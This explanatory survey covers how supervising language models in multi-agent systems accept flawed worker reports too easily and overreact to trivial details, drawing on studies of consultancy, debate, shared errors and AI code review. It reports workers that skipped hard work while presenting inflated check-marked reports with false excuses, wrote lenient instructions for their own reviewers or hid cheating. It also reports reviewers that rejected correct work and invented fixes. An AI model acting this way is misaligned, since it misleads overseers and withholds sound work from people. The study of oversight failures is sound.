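# How supervising language models misjudge their workers' reports: accepting conclusions too easily and overreacting to trivial details

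## What a supervising model does and the two ways it goes wrong

A large language model is a program that takes in text and writes a continuation of it. Developers turn it into an agent by giving it tools, such as a database connection or a command line, and running it in a loop, so that it can look something up, read the result and choose its next step. They now often join several agents into one system, and in a common design one model assigns the work and others do it. The supervisor is the model that assigns a task or receives its result, and decides what happens to that result. The worker is the model that carries out the task. It returns a report, which contains a conclusion, an account of what the worker did and any evidence it attaches.

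The supervisor therefore judges a text it did not write, about work it mostly did not see. It can accept a wrong conclusion because the report asserts it, or focus its criticism on points that do not matter. A single review can contain both errors, although they seem like opposites.

### From task to verdict

*Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (Masters, Vellanki and colleagues, 2025) describes a "manager agent" that first breaks a broad goal into a graph of smaller tasks, showing which tasks must wait for others. The manager then assigns each task to a worker, follows the progress and redraws the graph when something fails. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) treats the same layout as one of a few standard types. In its version, a central supervisor connected to each worker delegates tasks, then collects and combines the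 results.

Next the worker runs in its own context, the stretch of text a model has before it when it writes. According to *Subagents in the SDK*, Anthropic's documentation of a toolkit for building such systems, the worker usually starts with the project's standing instructions and its tools, but without the supervisor's conversation. The supervisor itself passes down only a written prompt, which must therefore include any file path, error message or earlier decision the worker needs. (The toolkit also allows a "fork", a worker that starts with a copy of the whole conversation.) The worker then reads files and runs commands, but the supervisor receives only the worker's final message.

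Once the supervisor has a report, it can accept the report and build on it, return it with objections, or replace the result by giving the task to another worker or doing the work itself. If it returns the report, the same worker may continue from where it stopped. Masters and colleagues give the example of a quarterly report for a client, in which one task's output fails verification and the manager halts the run to find another approach.

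Nothing in this sequence requires the supervisor to check anything. Anthropic's software scans a worker's final message before the supervisor reads it, but the scan looks for text that imitates system instructions or mentions permission settings, so a false conclusion in plain English gets through.

### Why the supervisor sees so little

The supervisor's view is narrow by design. Its context has a limited size, and every file it reads takes up room it needs for the rest of the job. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* walks through a simulated session in which a worker reads 6,100 tokens of files (a token is a short chunk of text, often a word or part of one) and the supervisor receives a 420-token result, about 7% of what the worker read. The numbers are illustrative and weren't measured on real jobs, but saving context is one of the main reasons to use workers.

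Masters and colleagues build the same limit into their mathematical model of the manager's job, a game with partial observation. The manager sees the task graph, facts about the workers and the chat history, but it may not directly see the contents of the documents and code that the workers produce, or their detailed logs. It can take an action to open a task's logs and outputs. So the supervisor could often find out what it doesn't know, but it has to decide when looking is worth the effort, and it has to base that decision mainly on the report itself.

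Information also gets lost when the supervisor instructs a worker. Reid and colleagues point out that workers in such a system generally can't see the full task. A supervisor may have a fact that would change the worker's conclusion but leave it out of the prompt, and then receive a report that doesn't account for it.

### An invented example

In an invented example, a shop's weekly revenue falls by 8%, and a supervisor asks a worker to find out why. The worker queries the sales data, draws a chart and reports that the fall is seasonal and that all checks passed.

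The conclusion is wrong. Someone changed a filter in the query that adds up the total, and the filter now drops every order from one region, even though customers there bought things as usual. The report also contains a small mistake in its chart, which plots revenue but has an axis labelled "orders".

The supervisor accepts the seasonal explanation, then asks for three rounds of changes to the chart, beginning with the label. The chart ends up correct, but the explanation is still wrong and the shop is still not counting one of its regions.

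The sentence about the checks may be true. If the checks only test that the query runs and returns a figure for each day, they pass even when a filter silently removes a region. The supervisor could have asked for a count of orders by region for this week and last, which would have exposed the fault in about a minute.

### Naming the errors

A report is flawed if its main conclusion is wrong or unsupported, and sound if its main conclusion is right. The supervisor made a false acceptance when it approved the worker's flawed report on the revenue.

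A false rejection is the reverse, where the supervisor returns or overrules a sound report. If the filter is unchanged and sales really do dip by 8% at this time of year, the worker's conclusion is right. The supervisor makes a false rejection if it sends the report back because "seasonal" sounds like a lazy answer, or overrules it with a theory about a broken payment page. If the worker then gives way and replaces its correct explanation with an incorrect one, the review has made the report worse. This is an example of overcorrection, which means judging correct work to be faulty or changing it for the worse during review.

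The complaint about the axis is a trivial finding, a criticism that may be true but would not change the conclusion or the decision that rests on it. The label is wrong, but with the right label revenue is still down by 8% and the cause is still unknown. Whether a finding is trivial depends on the decision, not the type of error. If the axis had given thousands as millions and the owner had meant to set a budget from the chart, a labelling error would have been the most important thing in the report.

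The review of the revenue report contains a false acceptance and several trivial findings. It contains no false rejection, even though the supervisor returned the report three times, because the report was flawed and should have been returned for a different reason. A log that records only "returned" or "accepted" would show a flawed report returned three times, which would make the supervisor look vigilant. In the version where the season really is to blame, the same three rounds over the chart would count as false rejections, because the supervisor kept returning a sound report over something that could not change its conclusion. To tell these cases apart, we need to know what the supervisor decided about the conclusion, separately from what it asked the worker to fix.

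### Agreement with a worker, flattery of a user, preference for one's own text

A supervisor accepts conclusions too easily and overreacts to small details for partly different reasons. One likely cause of false acceptance is agreement bias, a model's tendency to approve behaviour or claims placed before it, even when it could state the right standard unprompted. Agreement bias is easy to confuse with two better-known faults, sycophancy and self-preference. Sycophancy here means a model's tendency to tell its user what the user seems to want to hear. Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own text above comparable text from elsewhere.

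Any of these could lead to the seasonal explanation going through. What separates them is the change that would make the error go away:

- Suppose the shop's owner had remarked that it was probably the holidays. If the supervisor accepts the explanation with that remark in view and questions it without, the fault is sycophancy.
- Suppose supervisor and worker are copies of one model. If the supervisor grows more critical once a different model has written up the same findings, the fault is self-preference.
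- Suppose no user has voiced an opinion and the worker is a different model. Ask the supervisor, before it has seen any report, how one should investigate a sudden fall in revenue, and it puts missing data near the top of the list. Show it the report and it approves a conclusion that never ruled missing data out. That is agreement bias.

The distinction matters in practice because telling a supervisor not to flatter the user has no obvious effect on how it judges a worker's claims, and using different models for supervisor and worker removes at most the self-preference. A supervisor can also accept a false conclusion without being biased. If its 420 tokens contain no regional figures, it may simply be unable to detect the problem.

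On agreement among models, as opposed to agreement with people, Reid and colleagues assert that an agent typically accepts flawed input from another agent as a valid premise. They list "conformity bias", in which agents reinforce each other's errors, among the main ways such systems fail. They argue for this rather than measure it, and they rate the exposure to conformity bias as lower under a central supervisor than in a loose swarm of equals. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) seems to point the other way, since it sorts 3,211 failed runs under 26 detailed labels and finds sycophancy among the extremely rare ones. That count alone would be a poor guide to false acceptance, because whoever labels the run may see a supervisor that accepts a wrong report as failing to check rather than as sycophantic.

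### What the MAST study counted

Researchers have counted failed checks. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classifies how systems of several agents break down. Six experts read 150 traces, the full written records of runs, which averaged over 15,000 lines each. From these they identified 14 failure modes, listed as the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Three annotators refined the definitions until they agreed closely on how to apply them (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). OpenAI's o1 model then labeled a much larger set, which in the latest version of the paper holds 1,642 traces from seven frameworks.

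Two of the 14 modes concern missing or wrong verification. "No or incomplete verification" accounts for 8.2% and "incorrect verification" for 9.1%, or 17.3% together. The study's wider category of verification problems comes to 23.5% because it also includes runs that stopped too early. The shares of all 14 modes add up to about 100%, so they are best read as shares of the labelled failures, not of the runs. The 17.3% therefore doesn't mean that bad checking caused that share of runs to fail, especially as some of the labelled runs succeeded. The labelling is also imperfect. On a test set, o1 found about 77% of the labels that human experts had assigned.

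The systems are also old now. They used GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two open models, Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeLlama, so the percentages can't be assumed to apply to systems built today.

Cemri and colleagues found that many verifiers made only superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled or whether any "TODO" comments remained, even when their prompts told them to be thorough. ChatDev, a framework that imitates a software company with models as managers, programmers and reviewers, produced a chess program that passed this sort of inspection but failed when run. The inspection covered details as trivial as leftover comments, but nothing had tested the program against the rules of chess. This is the closest the study comes to showing both faults in one review, though it does not count how often they occur together.

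ChatDev did somewhat better when the researchers had it check the program against the overall objective and let a run end only after a senior agent confirmed that all reviews were satisfied. Its success rate on 32 programming tasks rose from 25.0% to 40.6%, a gain of five tasks, but it still failed most of them.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the MAST labels to runs of its own agents, which used newer models. Incorrect verification separated failed from successful runs more sharply than any other mode. It appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini-3-Flash, 83% and 43% with Kimi-K2, and 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. Part of this gap follows from the definition, since the label means approving an erroneous output and failed runs contain more erroneous outputs. Still, the problem clearly persisted in the models of 2025.

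None of these figures isolates cases where a supervisor misjudged a worker's report. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced failures to their source and found five kinds of origin under the single label of incorrect verification. In one, the verifier rubber-stamped a fabricated fact. In another, it re-derived a wrong decision from the same inputs, and in a third, it validated a solution to the wrong task after a garbled handoff. In the shop, the second kind would be a supervisor that reruns the revenue query with the same filter, gets the same 8% fall and wrongly treats it as confirmation.

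Excessive criticism is even harder to find in this data, because none of the 14 MAST modes specifically covers a reviewer that rejects correct work or fusses over details. Three rounds of changes to a chart might be counted as "step repetition", the needless redoing of finished steps, which is the most common mode at 15.7%. The study does not record how much of this repetition began with a supervisor's pointless objection.

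## Why a supervisor accepts a worker's conclusion

The supervisor in the shop could have approved the seasonal explanation for one or more of four reasons. The worker's report may have made the job look finished. Nobody argued for a different cause. The supervisor may tend to make the same mistakes as the worker. Or it may have expected a seasonal decline when it assigned the task, and then favoured the report because it matched. The evidence for these reasons ranges from one person's working experience to experiments with thousands of questions.

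### Reports that make the work look finished

A worker reports on its own work, and its training may have taught it to make that report look good. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a task is hard to check, the grader can't always tell complete work from work that only looks complete, so hiding a gap can raise the model's score.

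AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tentatively blames this kind of training for problems he saw in his own projects, which he described in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026). In some of these projects, one model plans and hands out tasks, others carry them out, and further models review the results. The workers often skipped the harder parts of a task and then returned a long list of what they had done, sometimes with check marks. When a reviewer pointed out a gap, the worker might cite a lack of time, though it had no deadline, or call the missing part a documented limitation. Reviewers often accepted these excuses.

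Reviewers occasionally passed cheating even when their instructions described that exact kind, and they missed much more when nobody had told them what to look for. Workers that launched their own reviewers sometimes wrote instructions that made the review more lenient. Greenblatt also found that reviewers' ratings could be a surprisingly poor measure of real progress, partly because the runs that cheated got less done but looked better.

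One of his cases looks a lot like agreement bias. Several workers had tried to solve the same problem in parallel, and he asked another model to merge their solutions and describe the differences. One solution got its high score by blatant cheating. The merging model didn't flag this, and he wasted time having it tune the combined result. When he finally asked about cheating, the model confirmed it at once. It could evidently recognise the cheating, but didn't mention it while merging the solutions.

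All these observations come from one researcher, who describes how a write-up can mislead a reviewer but did not measure how often this happens. He worked mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and newer models may behave differently. His tasks were unusually difficult and hard to check, which is where he expects the problem to be worst. He also writes that a separate reviewer usually gives a mostly accurate picture. He thought it about 70% likely that the problem would shrink greatly within a year.

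Reviewers seemed to be worse at judging a project when the system running it had already used regular reviews to steer the work. Greenblatt presumes that the work had to some extent adapted to what reviewers reward. If he is right, a supervisor that keeps returning a report for revision until it has no objections will partly select for reports that are good at convincing it.

### One adviser and no opponent

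Even if the worker writes candidly, the supervisor hears the case for only one conclusion. Researchers have tested judges in this position since 2023, in a set-up called consultancy. The judge chooses between two answers to a question. A single adviser, who usually has information the judge lacks, argues for one answer and, in most versions, replies to the judge's questions. The experimenters choose which answer the adviser defends, and half the time they choose the wrong one. A supervisor with one report is in much the same position as this judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes a similar comparison for a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

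In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested judges on reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens. Only the adviser could read the story, but a tool showed the judge whether the adviser's quotations were genuine. With no adviser, model judges chose the right answer 48% of the time, about the same as guessing. One adviser raised this to 54%, and two advisers arguing for opposite answers raised it to 76%. Human judges scored higher in all three conditions, at 60%, 78% and 88%. A model judge that could read the whole story scored 92.5%.

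The 54% hides what a designer of supervisors would most like to know, which is how often the judge accepted good advice and how often it accepted bad advice. We can recover the difference between the two. Since the adviser defended the right and the wrong answer equally often, accuracy is the average of the rate at which the judge accepted right advice and the rate at which it rejected wrong advice. It follows that

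acceptance of right advice − acceptance of wrong advice = 2 × accuracy − 1.

The model judges accepted advisers who were right only 8 percentage points more often than advisers who were wrong, compared with 56 points for the human judges. The model judges could have believed nearly everyone or picked almost at random, since either habit gives an accuracy of about 50%.

Khan and colleagues also made the advisers more persuasive by having each one write several versions of an argument and send the one that another model rated most convincing. The judge did worse as the advisers became more persuasive, because the selection improved arguments for wrong answers more than arguments for right ones. This result comes closest to measuring the effect Greenblatt describes, although his workers were reporting on their own work and these advisers had been told to defend an answer.

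The researchers reviewed the human judges' mistakes and found that the most common one with a single adviser was failing to get the crucial quotations from an adviser who was defending the wrong answer. In the shop example, the missing quotation would be the count of orders by region.

A worker normally reports what it believes it found, so an adviser told to defend a wrong answer is a poor stand-in for one. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested a closer match by letting the adviser choose its own answer in one version of their experiments, which covered nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and reading comprehension. The judge found the adviser equally convincing whether its choice was right or wrong. When a second model argued against the chosen answer, the judge rejected wrong choices much more often and accepted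 right ones slightly less often. Kenton and colleagues caution that the original form of consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat, because the adviser must argue for the wrong answer half the time.

These experiments used models such as GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are now history. Two later studies found the same weakness in different judges:

- *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy slipped from 61.4% to 60.0% after they heard a single AI adviser, and rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate. The single adviser also tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right.
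- *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. Its verdicts fitted a judge that defers to the single adviser whatever it had believed beforehand. But debate left it no more accurate than a single adviser did. Debate helped when the judge had started with the right belief and hurt when it had started with the wrong one, and the two effects cancelled out.

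Judges have deferred to a lone adviser in several settings, and adding an opponent doesn't fix this for every judge. The opponent may not need to rebut anything. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) includes a version in which the judge reads separate arguments for both answers side by side, with no replies between them. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), this was the strongest alternative to debate in the 2024 study. The trouble with a single report may be partly that the judge has no argument for the other answer to compare it with.

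A single adviser doesn't always persuade the judge. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), which introduced consultancy, found that people defending a wrong answer deceived human judges 40% of the time. But with AI advisers, the judges were right more often when the adviser defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%), apparently because the AI lied so badly that the judges could tell. One-sided advice misleads judges when it is argued well, and models have become better at arguing since 2023.

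The experiments differ from supervision in two major ways. The judge in the reading tasks could not open the story, whereas a supervisor can often open a log or run a query. Consultancy still shows what happens when a judge has only the adviser's words to go on, and a supervisor that could check but doesn't is in the same position. The adviser was also wrong half the time, so the results don't show how much harm to expect from a more reliable worker. If a worker is right nine times in ten, a supervisor that approves everything will also be right nine times in ten but will catch none of the errors.

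### Making the same mistakes as the worker

A supervisor can also approve a wrong conclusion because it would have reached the same one. Two models that learned from much of the same text may share a false belief or a bad habit, and copies of one model share nearly all of them. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives a harmless example from an experiment in which agents built a game together. Of 30 agents running on the same model, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". A supervisor and worker this similar could both wrongly attribute a dip in revenue to the season.

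To find out whether two models share mistakes, it isn't enough to count how often they agree. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions even if their errors have nothing to do with each other. A measure called error consistency, which researchers first used to compare image-recognition programs with people, corrects for this. Let a₁ and a₂ be the two models' accuracies, and c_obs the share of questions on which both are right or both are wrong. If the errors were independent, we would expect that share to be

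c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

and error consistency is the agreement beyond this, as a fraction of the most there could be:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Suppose supervisor and worker are each right on 80% of questions. If their errors were independent, c_exp would be 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. If c_obs is 0.84, then k = 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5. Both models are then wrong on 12% of the questions, and each is wrong alone on another 8%. So when the worker is wrong, the supervisor is also wrong 60% of the time (12/20), compared with 20% if their errors were independent. The supervisor is therefore a far weaker check on the worker when they share errors this often, even though its accuracy is still 80%.

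*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) identifies two faults in this measure. The measure counts two models as agreeing when they give different wrong answers, so a pair that is always wrong in different ways would look perfectly alike. It also ignores the probabilities the models assign to their answers. If one model puts 49% on an answer and the other 51%, the measure may count them as disagreeing although they hardly differ.

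Their replacement, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), applies to multiple-choice questions. It multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option, then adds up the products. The sum is the chance that both models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. The average of this sum over all questions replaces c_obs. c_exp becomes the agreement expected between two independent models that put the same average probability on the right answer as the real ones do and spread the rest evenly over the wrong options. The final formula has the same form as before. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models of their accuracy would, and higher scores mean their mistakes are more alike.

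Goel and colleagues then asked whether judges favour models that resemble them. They had 39 models answer 8,707 exam questions in 14 subjects, once as multiple choice and once in free text. Nine judge models marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge.

The correlation between a judge's marks and its similarity to the model it was marking averaged 0.84. Much of this is because accurate models deserve better marks and also resemble capable judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but remained statistically significant for all nine. In one example, Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from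 Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%, so the judge ranked them in the wrong order and seems to have marked both too generously.

The bias therefore extends beyond self-preference, and using a different model as the supervisor doesn't remove it if the two models make similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues also report that models' mistakes have become more alike as models have become more capable. If that continues, two strong models from different companies will check each other less well than their separate accuracies suggest.

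The study can't establish why the judges were lenient. A judge may approve a wrong answer because it would make the same mistake itself or because it favors a familiar way of reasoning, and either would produce the same correlation. The judges also marked short exam answers from memory, so they had no way to discover errors they shared with the model they were judging. A supervisor that looks at the orders by region might discover an error it shared with the worker.

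### Favouring its own earlier choice

By the time a report arrives, the supervisor has already made decisions about the task. For example, it may have told the worker to look at seasonal patterns first, so a report that confirms a seasonal explanation also supports that decision.

People tend to think better of an option once they have chosen it, which psychologists call choice-supportive bias. Zhuang, Cao and colleagues tested language models for this bias in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (2025). In their main experiment, one agent chose between two candidates, each with three good traits, three bad ones and three neutral ones that the researchers shuffled at random. A second agent learned of the decision and interpreted both candidates' neutral traits. GPT-4o then scored how favourable each interpretation was, from −5 to 5.

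The researchers ran this 50 times on each of 19 models. Most models described the chosen candidate's neutral traits in neutral or favourable terms, and every model described the rejected candidate's unfavourably. The bias was stronger when the prompt said that a candidate "was chosen by you" (average scores of 3.50 for the chosen candidate and −2.3 for the rejected one) than when it said only "was chosen" (2.30 and −1.6). The 284 people who did a similar task were also biased, with averages of 2.11 and −2.17, and many of the models were less biased than they were. Larger models tended to be less biased than smaller ones of the same family.

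The "by you" result is the most relevant to a supervisor, because a supervisor's context usually contains its own plan in its own words. But the traits were neutral and neither candidate was the right choice, so the experiment shows a slant in interpretation, not a failure to notice an error and reject a false conclusion. Zhuang and colleagues leave open what happens in more complex agent systems.

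If supervisors do have this bias, it should produce a different pattern of errors from the other causes. A supervisor that defends its plan will be too easy on reports that fit the plan and too hard on reports that contradict it, including correct ones. After giving instructions to study the season, it would be more sceptical of the worker that discovers the missing region than of the worker that got it wrong.

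### Evidence that supervisors can resist

Some experiments suggest that an agent in charge doesn't give way so easily. In *Belief in Authority*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) had two agents discuss which of two pieces of writing was better. One had the role "General Public", and the other had one of nine authoritative roles, including Judge, Expert and Supervisor. The General Public agent spoke first, and the researchers tracked both agents' preferences over the 12-turn conversation.

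The ordinary agent's preference usually moved towards the authority's. With GPT-4o on one set of texts, the agent shared the Supervisor's preference in 66.3% of cases at first and in 76.3% by the fourth turn. With DeepSeek R1, the share rose from 82.5% to 93.8%.

To find out which agent was responsible for the effect of authority, Choi and colleagues took conversations between two ordinary agents and changed only the second speaker's label. The second GPT-4o agent shared the first speaker's opening preference in 91.3% of cases without the new label and in 65.0% with the label "Supervisor". The researchers conclude that authority works mainly because the agent who has it holds its position, while the other agent is flexible.

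On this evidence, the title of supervisor makes a model less inclined to accept what a worker has just told it. But for DeepSeek R1 the same drop was only from 93.8% to 86.3%, and there was no drop on the second set of texts. GPT-4o in authoritative roles also often gave both texts the same score, which may explain part of its apparent independence. The study tested only these two models and deliberately used a task with no correct answer, so it can't show whether holding firm was wise. Both agents could also read the texts they were discussing, whereas a supervisor often can't see what its worker saw.

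An Anthropic test with right answers gives some reason for optimism about newer models. A listening agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not see. It relied on partly overlapping reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered, and nobody warned the listener that a source might be unreliable. The listener could still catch the liar by noticing contradictions between the reports. Newer models did this better. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85, while that of the Sonnet models fell as low as 0.62.

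The result with four overlapping scouts shows that newer models can use a contradiction when they have one, but not that they will notice a false report when it is the only one they have. A supervisor with one report has nothing to compare it with unless it looks for more evidence.

### Why more distrust is not a cure

Anthropic's second test shows a problem with telling a gullible supervisor to trust its workers less. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, for instance in hiring or buying a property. The facts they all knew favored the wrong option. The decisive facts for the right one were divided among them, so each agent knew something the others didn't. To succeed, the agents had to share what only they knew, and the others had to believe them even when this contradicted the apparent consensus.

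Groups of Mythos 5 agents voted for the right option about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts came close to 100%. The members of each group had the facts between them, but most groups failed to share them or act on them.

A listener that discounts whatever it can't confirm will do better with the lying scout, but in the group it will also discount the one colleague with the decisive fact. Anthropic concludes that raising or lowering trust across the board fixes one problem by making the other worse. The agents in both tests were peers, so the results apply to supervisors only by analogy. The analogy is close, though, because a worker is often the only agent that has seen the evidence. If a worker reports that a region has vanished from the data, a supervisor that distrusts all surprising claims will send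 back the most useful report it could have received.

With the 8-point difference from the consultancy experiments, making a supervisor stricter can mean rejecting many more sound reports for each extra flawed one it catches. In an invented batch of 100 reports, 80 are sound and 20 are flawed. A supervisor that accepts 90% of the sound reports and 82% of the flawed ones makes about 16 false acceptances and 8 false rejections. If it becomes stricter and accepts 50% and 42%, false acceptances fall to about 8, but false rejections rise to 40. It catches about 8 more flawed reports but rejects 32 more sound ones, because it is still almost as bad at telling them apart.

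Greenblatt found that models sometimes take a request to look for issues as a hint that an issue exists. One model kept asking him where the issue was, even though there was none.

Mythos 5 did best on both of Anthropic's tests. It had to doubt the scout whose reports conflicted with the others and believe the colleague who brought a relevant new fact, so it couldn't have done best just by being more suspicious or more trusting than the other models. A supervisor also needs to be able to base its trust in each claim on the evidence for it, and telling it to be sceptical doesn't give it that evidence.

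## Why a supervisor overreacts to trivial details

The supervisor in the shop approved the wrong explanation for the fall in revenue, then spent three rounds on a chart's axis label. One possible reason is that a model given the job of reviewing will report problems whether or not there are any. It may also have picked the label because it could check it by looking at the report, whereas checking the cause of the fall required data it didn't have. Or it may have had no way to rank problems by severity, and so treated a wrong label as seriously as a missing region.

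Experimental evidence suggests that the way someone asks for a review can itself produce findings. The ideas about checkable details and the missing scale are conjectures. They fit recorded cases, but the researchers who recorded those cases did not set out to test these ideas.

### A mistaken finding and a trivial one

*A Note on Code Quality Score* (Wong, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) describes a code-reviewing system that Meta rolled out to more than 5,000 of its engineers. One language model lists possible problems in a code change, and a second scores each problem before the engineer sees it. Wong and colleagues admit that even the best models often raise misleading or trivial issues, and give an example of each.

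The model gave a misleading warning of a possible memory leak in a line of C++ that contained the keyword "new". This keyword normally reserves memory that the program must later release. But the line used placement new, a variant that builds an object in memory the program already holds, so it reserved no memory that could leak.

In the trivial case, the model noticed that three functions fetched the same object in the same way, and suggested moving the shared code into its own function. Wong and colleagues don't dispute the repetition, but they object that the code was a simple three-line fetch and hardly worth extracting.

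The memory warning would have been important if true, but anyone who knows about placement new can see that it is false. The remark about repeated code is true, so an engineer can only reply that it doesn't matter, and other engineers may disagree. Developers who tested an early version of the tool complained that it was too picky about incomplete docstrings, the short descriptions that programmers attach to functions. Docstrings would be irrelevant if the reviewer only had to decide whether the program adds up revenue correctly, but they may matter for a tool that is supposed to keep code readable.

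### Asking for faults

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured how models judge correct code. They used more than 700 short Python tasks from three standard collections, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Each task had a description of what the program should do, a correct program and a faulty one. Five models read the programs one at a time, without running them, and judged whether each met its description.

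The researchers asked the question in three ways, requesting a yes or no alone, a yes or no with a short explanation, or a yes or no followed, if the answer was no, by an explanation and a corrected program. The table gives the results on HumanEval. In each cell, the first figure is the percentage of correct programs that the model rejected, and the second is the percentage of faulty programs that it accepted.

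| Model | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 / 2.4 | 58.5 / 0.0 | 73.2 / 0.0 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 26.2 / 2.4 | 34.1 / 1.2 | 36.0 / 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 / 8.5 | 23.2 / 7.3 | 34.1 / 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 / 17.1 | 86.6 / 6.7 | 84.1 / 6.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9 / 6.7 | 31.1 / 14.6 | 48.8 / 4.9 |

Every model rejected at least a quarter of the correct programs even when it only had to answer yes or no. When also asked for an explanation, GPT-4o and Llama rejected far more correct programs, while Mistral rejected fewer on all three collections. Asking for a fix too made all five models reject more correct programs on all three collections than the yes-or-no question alone did. On MBPP, GPT-4o's rejection rate for correct programs rose from 35.9% to 87.9%.

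The models usually accepted fewer faulty programs, but this improvement was small compared with the increase in false rejections. On HumanEval, the longest version of the question prevented 4 of GPT-4o's false acceptances and added 77 false rejections. On MBPP, it prevented nearly all of 19 false acceptances and added 267 false rejections. Jin and Chen note that this might still be worthwhile where accepting faulty code would be intolerable.

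Asking for reasons made these models' judgments worse, even though people often ask a model to explain itself so that it will think more carefully. The models had to give the verdict before the explanation, so the request itself, not the written explanation, must have changed the verdict. One possibility is that a model takes a request for a fix as a sign that something needs fixing, as Greenblatt's model did when it kept asking him where the issue was. Jin and Chen also suggest that the longer prompts may have led the models to apply stricter criteria, such as good programming practice, instead of the stated requirement. They used only one wording for each version of the question, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

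Some answers suggest that a model rejected a program without a reason. When GPT-4o was used to check whether each explanation supported its verdict, it found 61 contradictions among its own answers. In 93% of these, it had rejected a program that its explanation described as correct. When a model "fixed" a correct program, the new version often behaved exactly like the old one. The model had supplied a fix because the prompt called for one.

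Most of the false rejections were not about trivial details, though. Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 of the explanations by their main complaint:

- 48.2% claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which it would fail.
- 14.1% faulted the program for breaking a requirement that the description didn't contain.
- 13.2% wrongly claimed an error at a boundary, such as "less than" where the program needed "less than or equal to".
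- 11.7% misread the description.

Complaints about style, speed or rounding were rare, so this is overcorrection rather than nitpicking. A reviewer under pressure to find something may invent a serious fault as readily as it picks on a small one. But the study probably understates how often models nitpick, because they were asked only whether the program met its description. The longest prompt also included instructions to ignore indentation errors and missing type hints. A supervisor with a general instruction to review a report has much more room to make small complaints.

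A difference of a few percentage points in these results may mean little, because Claude's false rejection rate on HumanEval with the longest prompt is 36.0% in the main results but 46.0% in the baseline for a later experiment with the same prompt. Some of the programs counted as correct may also follow only one of several reasonable readings of the description. The programs were short, and newer models have since replaced all five that were tested.

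### How much of an AI review is trivial

Reviewing a scientific paper is closer to a supervisor's job, because the reviewer has to decide what is worth criticising. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 45 scientists assessed reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some were the human referees' reviews, which the journals had published, and the others were written by agents running on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The agents could read the manuscript, the supplementary files and any accompanying code, and could search the web. Each agent could make at most five criticisms of a paper.

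The scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms. They judged whether each one was correct and how significant the correct ones were. For those that were at least marginally significant, they also judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence.

The AI reviewers did well overall. On average, 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms of a paper were correct, well supported and in the top category for significance, compared with 48.2% for the paper's best human referee, as chosen by the scientist assessing it. Claude (53.1%) and Gemini (50.2%) did not differ significantly from the best referee, and all three models scored higher than the worst referee (36.2%).

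The AI reviewers' criticisms were factually correct 82% to 86% of the time, compared with 92% for the best referee. But their correct criticisms were less trivial, averaging 1.53 to 1.61 on a scale of significance from 0 to 2, compared with 1.39 for the best referee. The scientists were a little less impressed when they compared whole reviews. They thought GPT-5.2 matched or beat the best referee on 48.6% of papers.

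The limit of five criticisms may have helped the AI reviewers, because it gave them a reason to leave out small points. The human referees had no limit and averaged 8.8 criticisms each. Kim and colleagues later built an automatic test from these papers, in which a model rates the criticisms, and the results were mixed. When they raised GPT-5.4's limit from 5 criticisms to 15, it made about twice as many, and the share that passed on all three counts stayed at about 95%, so a model doesn't have to fill extra space with trivia. With the limit of five, 71% of Claude Opus 4.7's criticisms passed, compared with 58% in a different reviewing service that set no limit and produced nearly 19 criticisms per paper. The two services differ in other ways, so the limit may not explain the gap.

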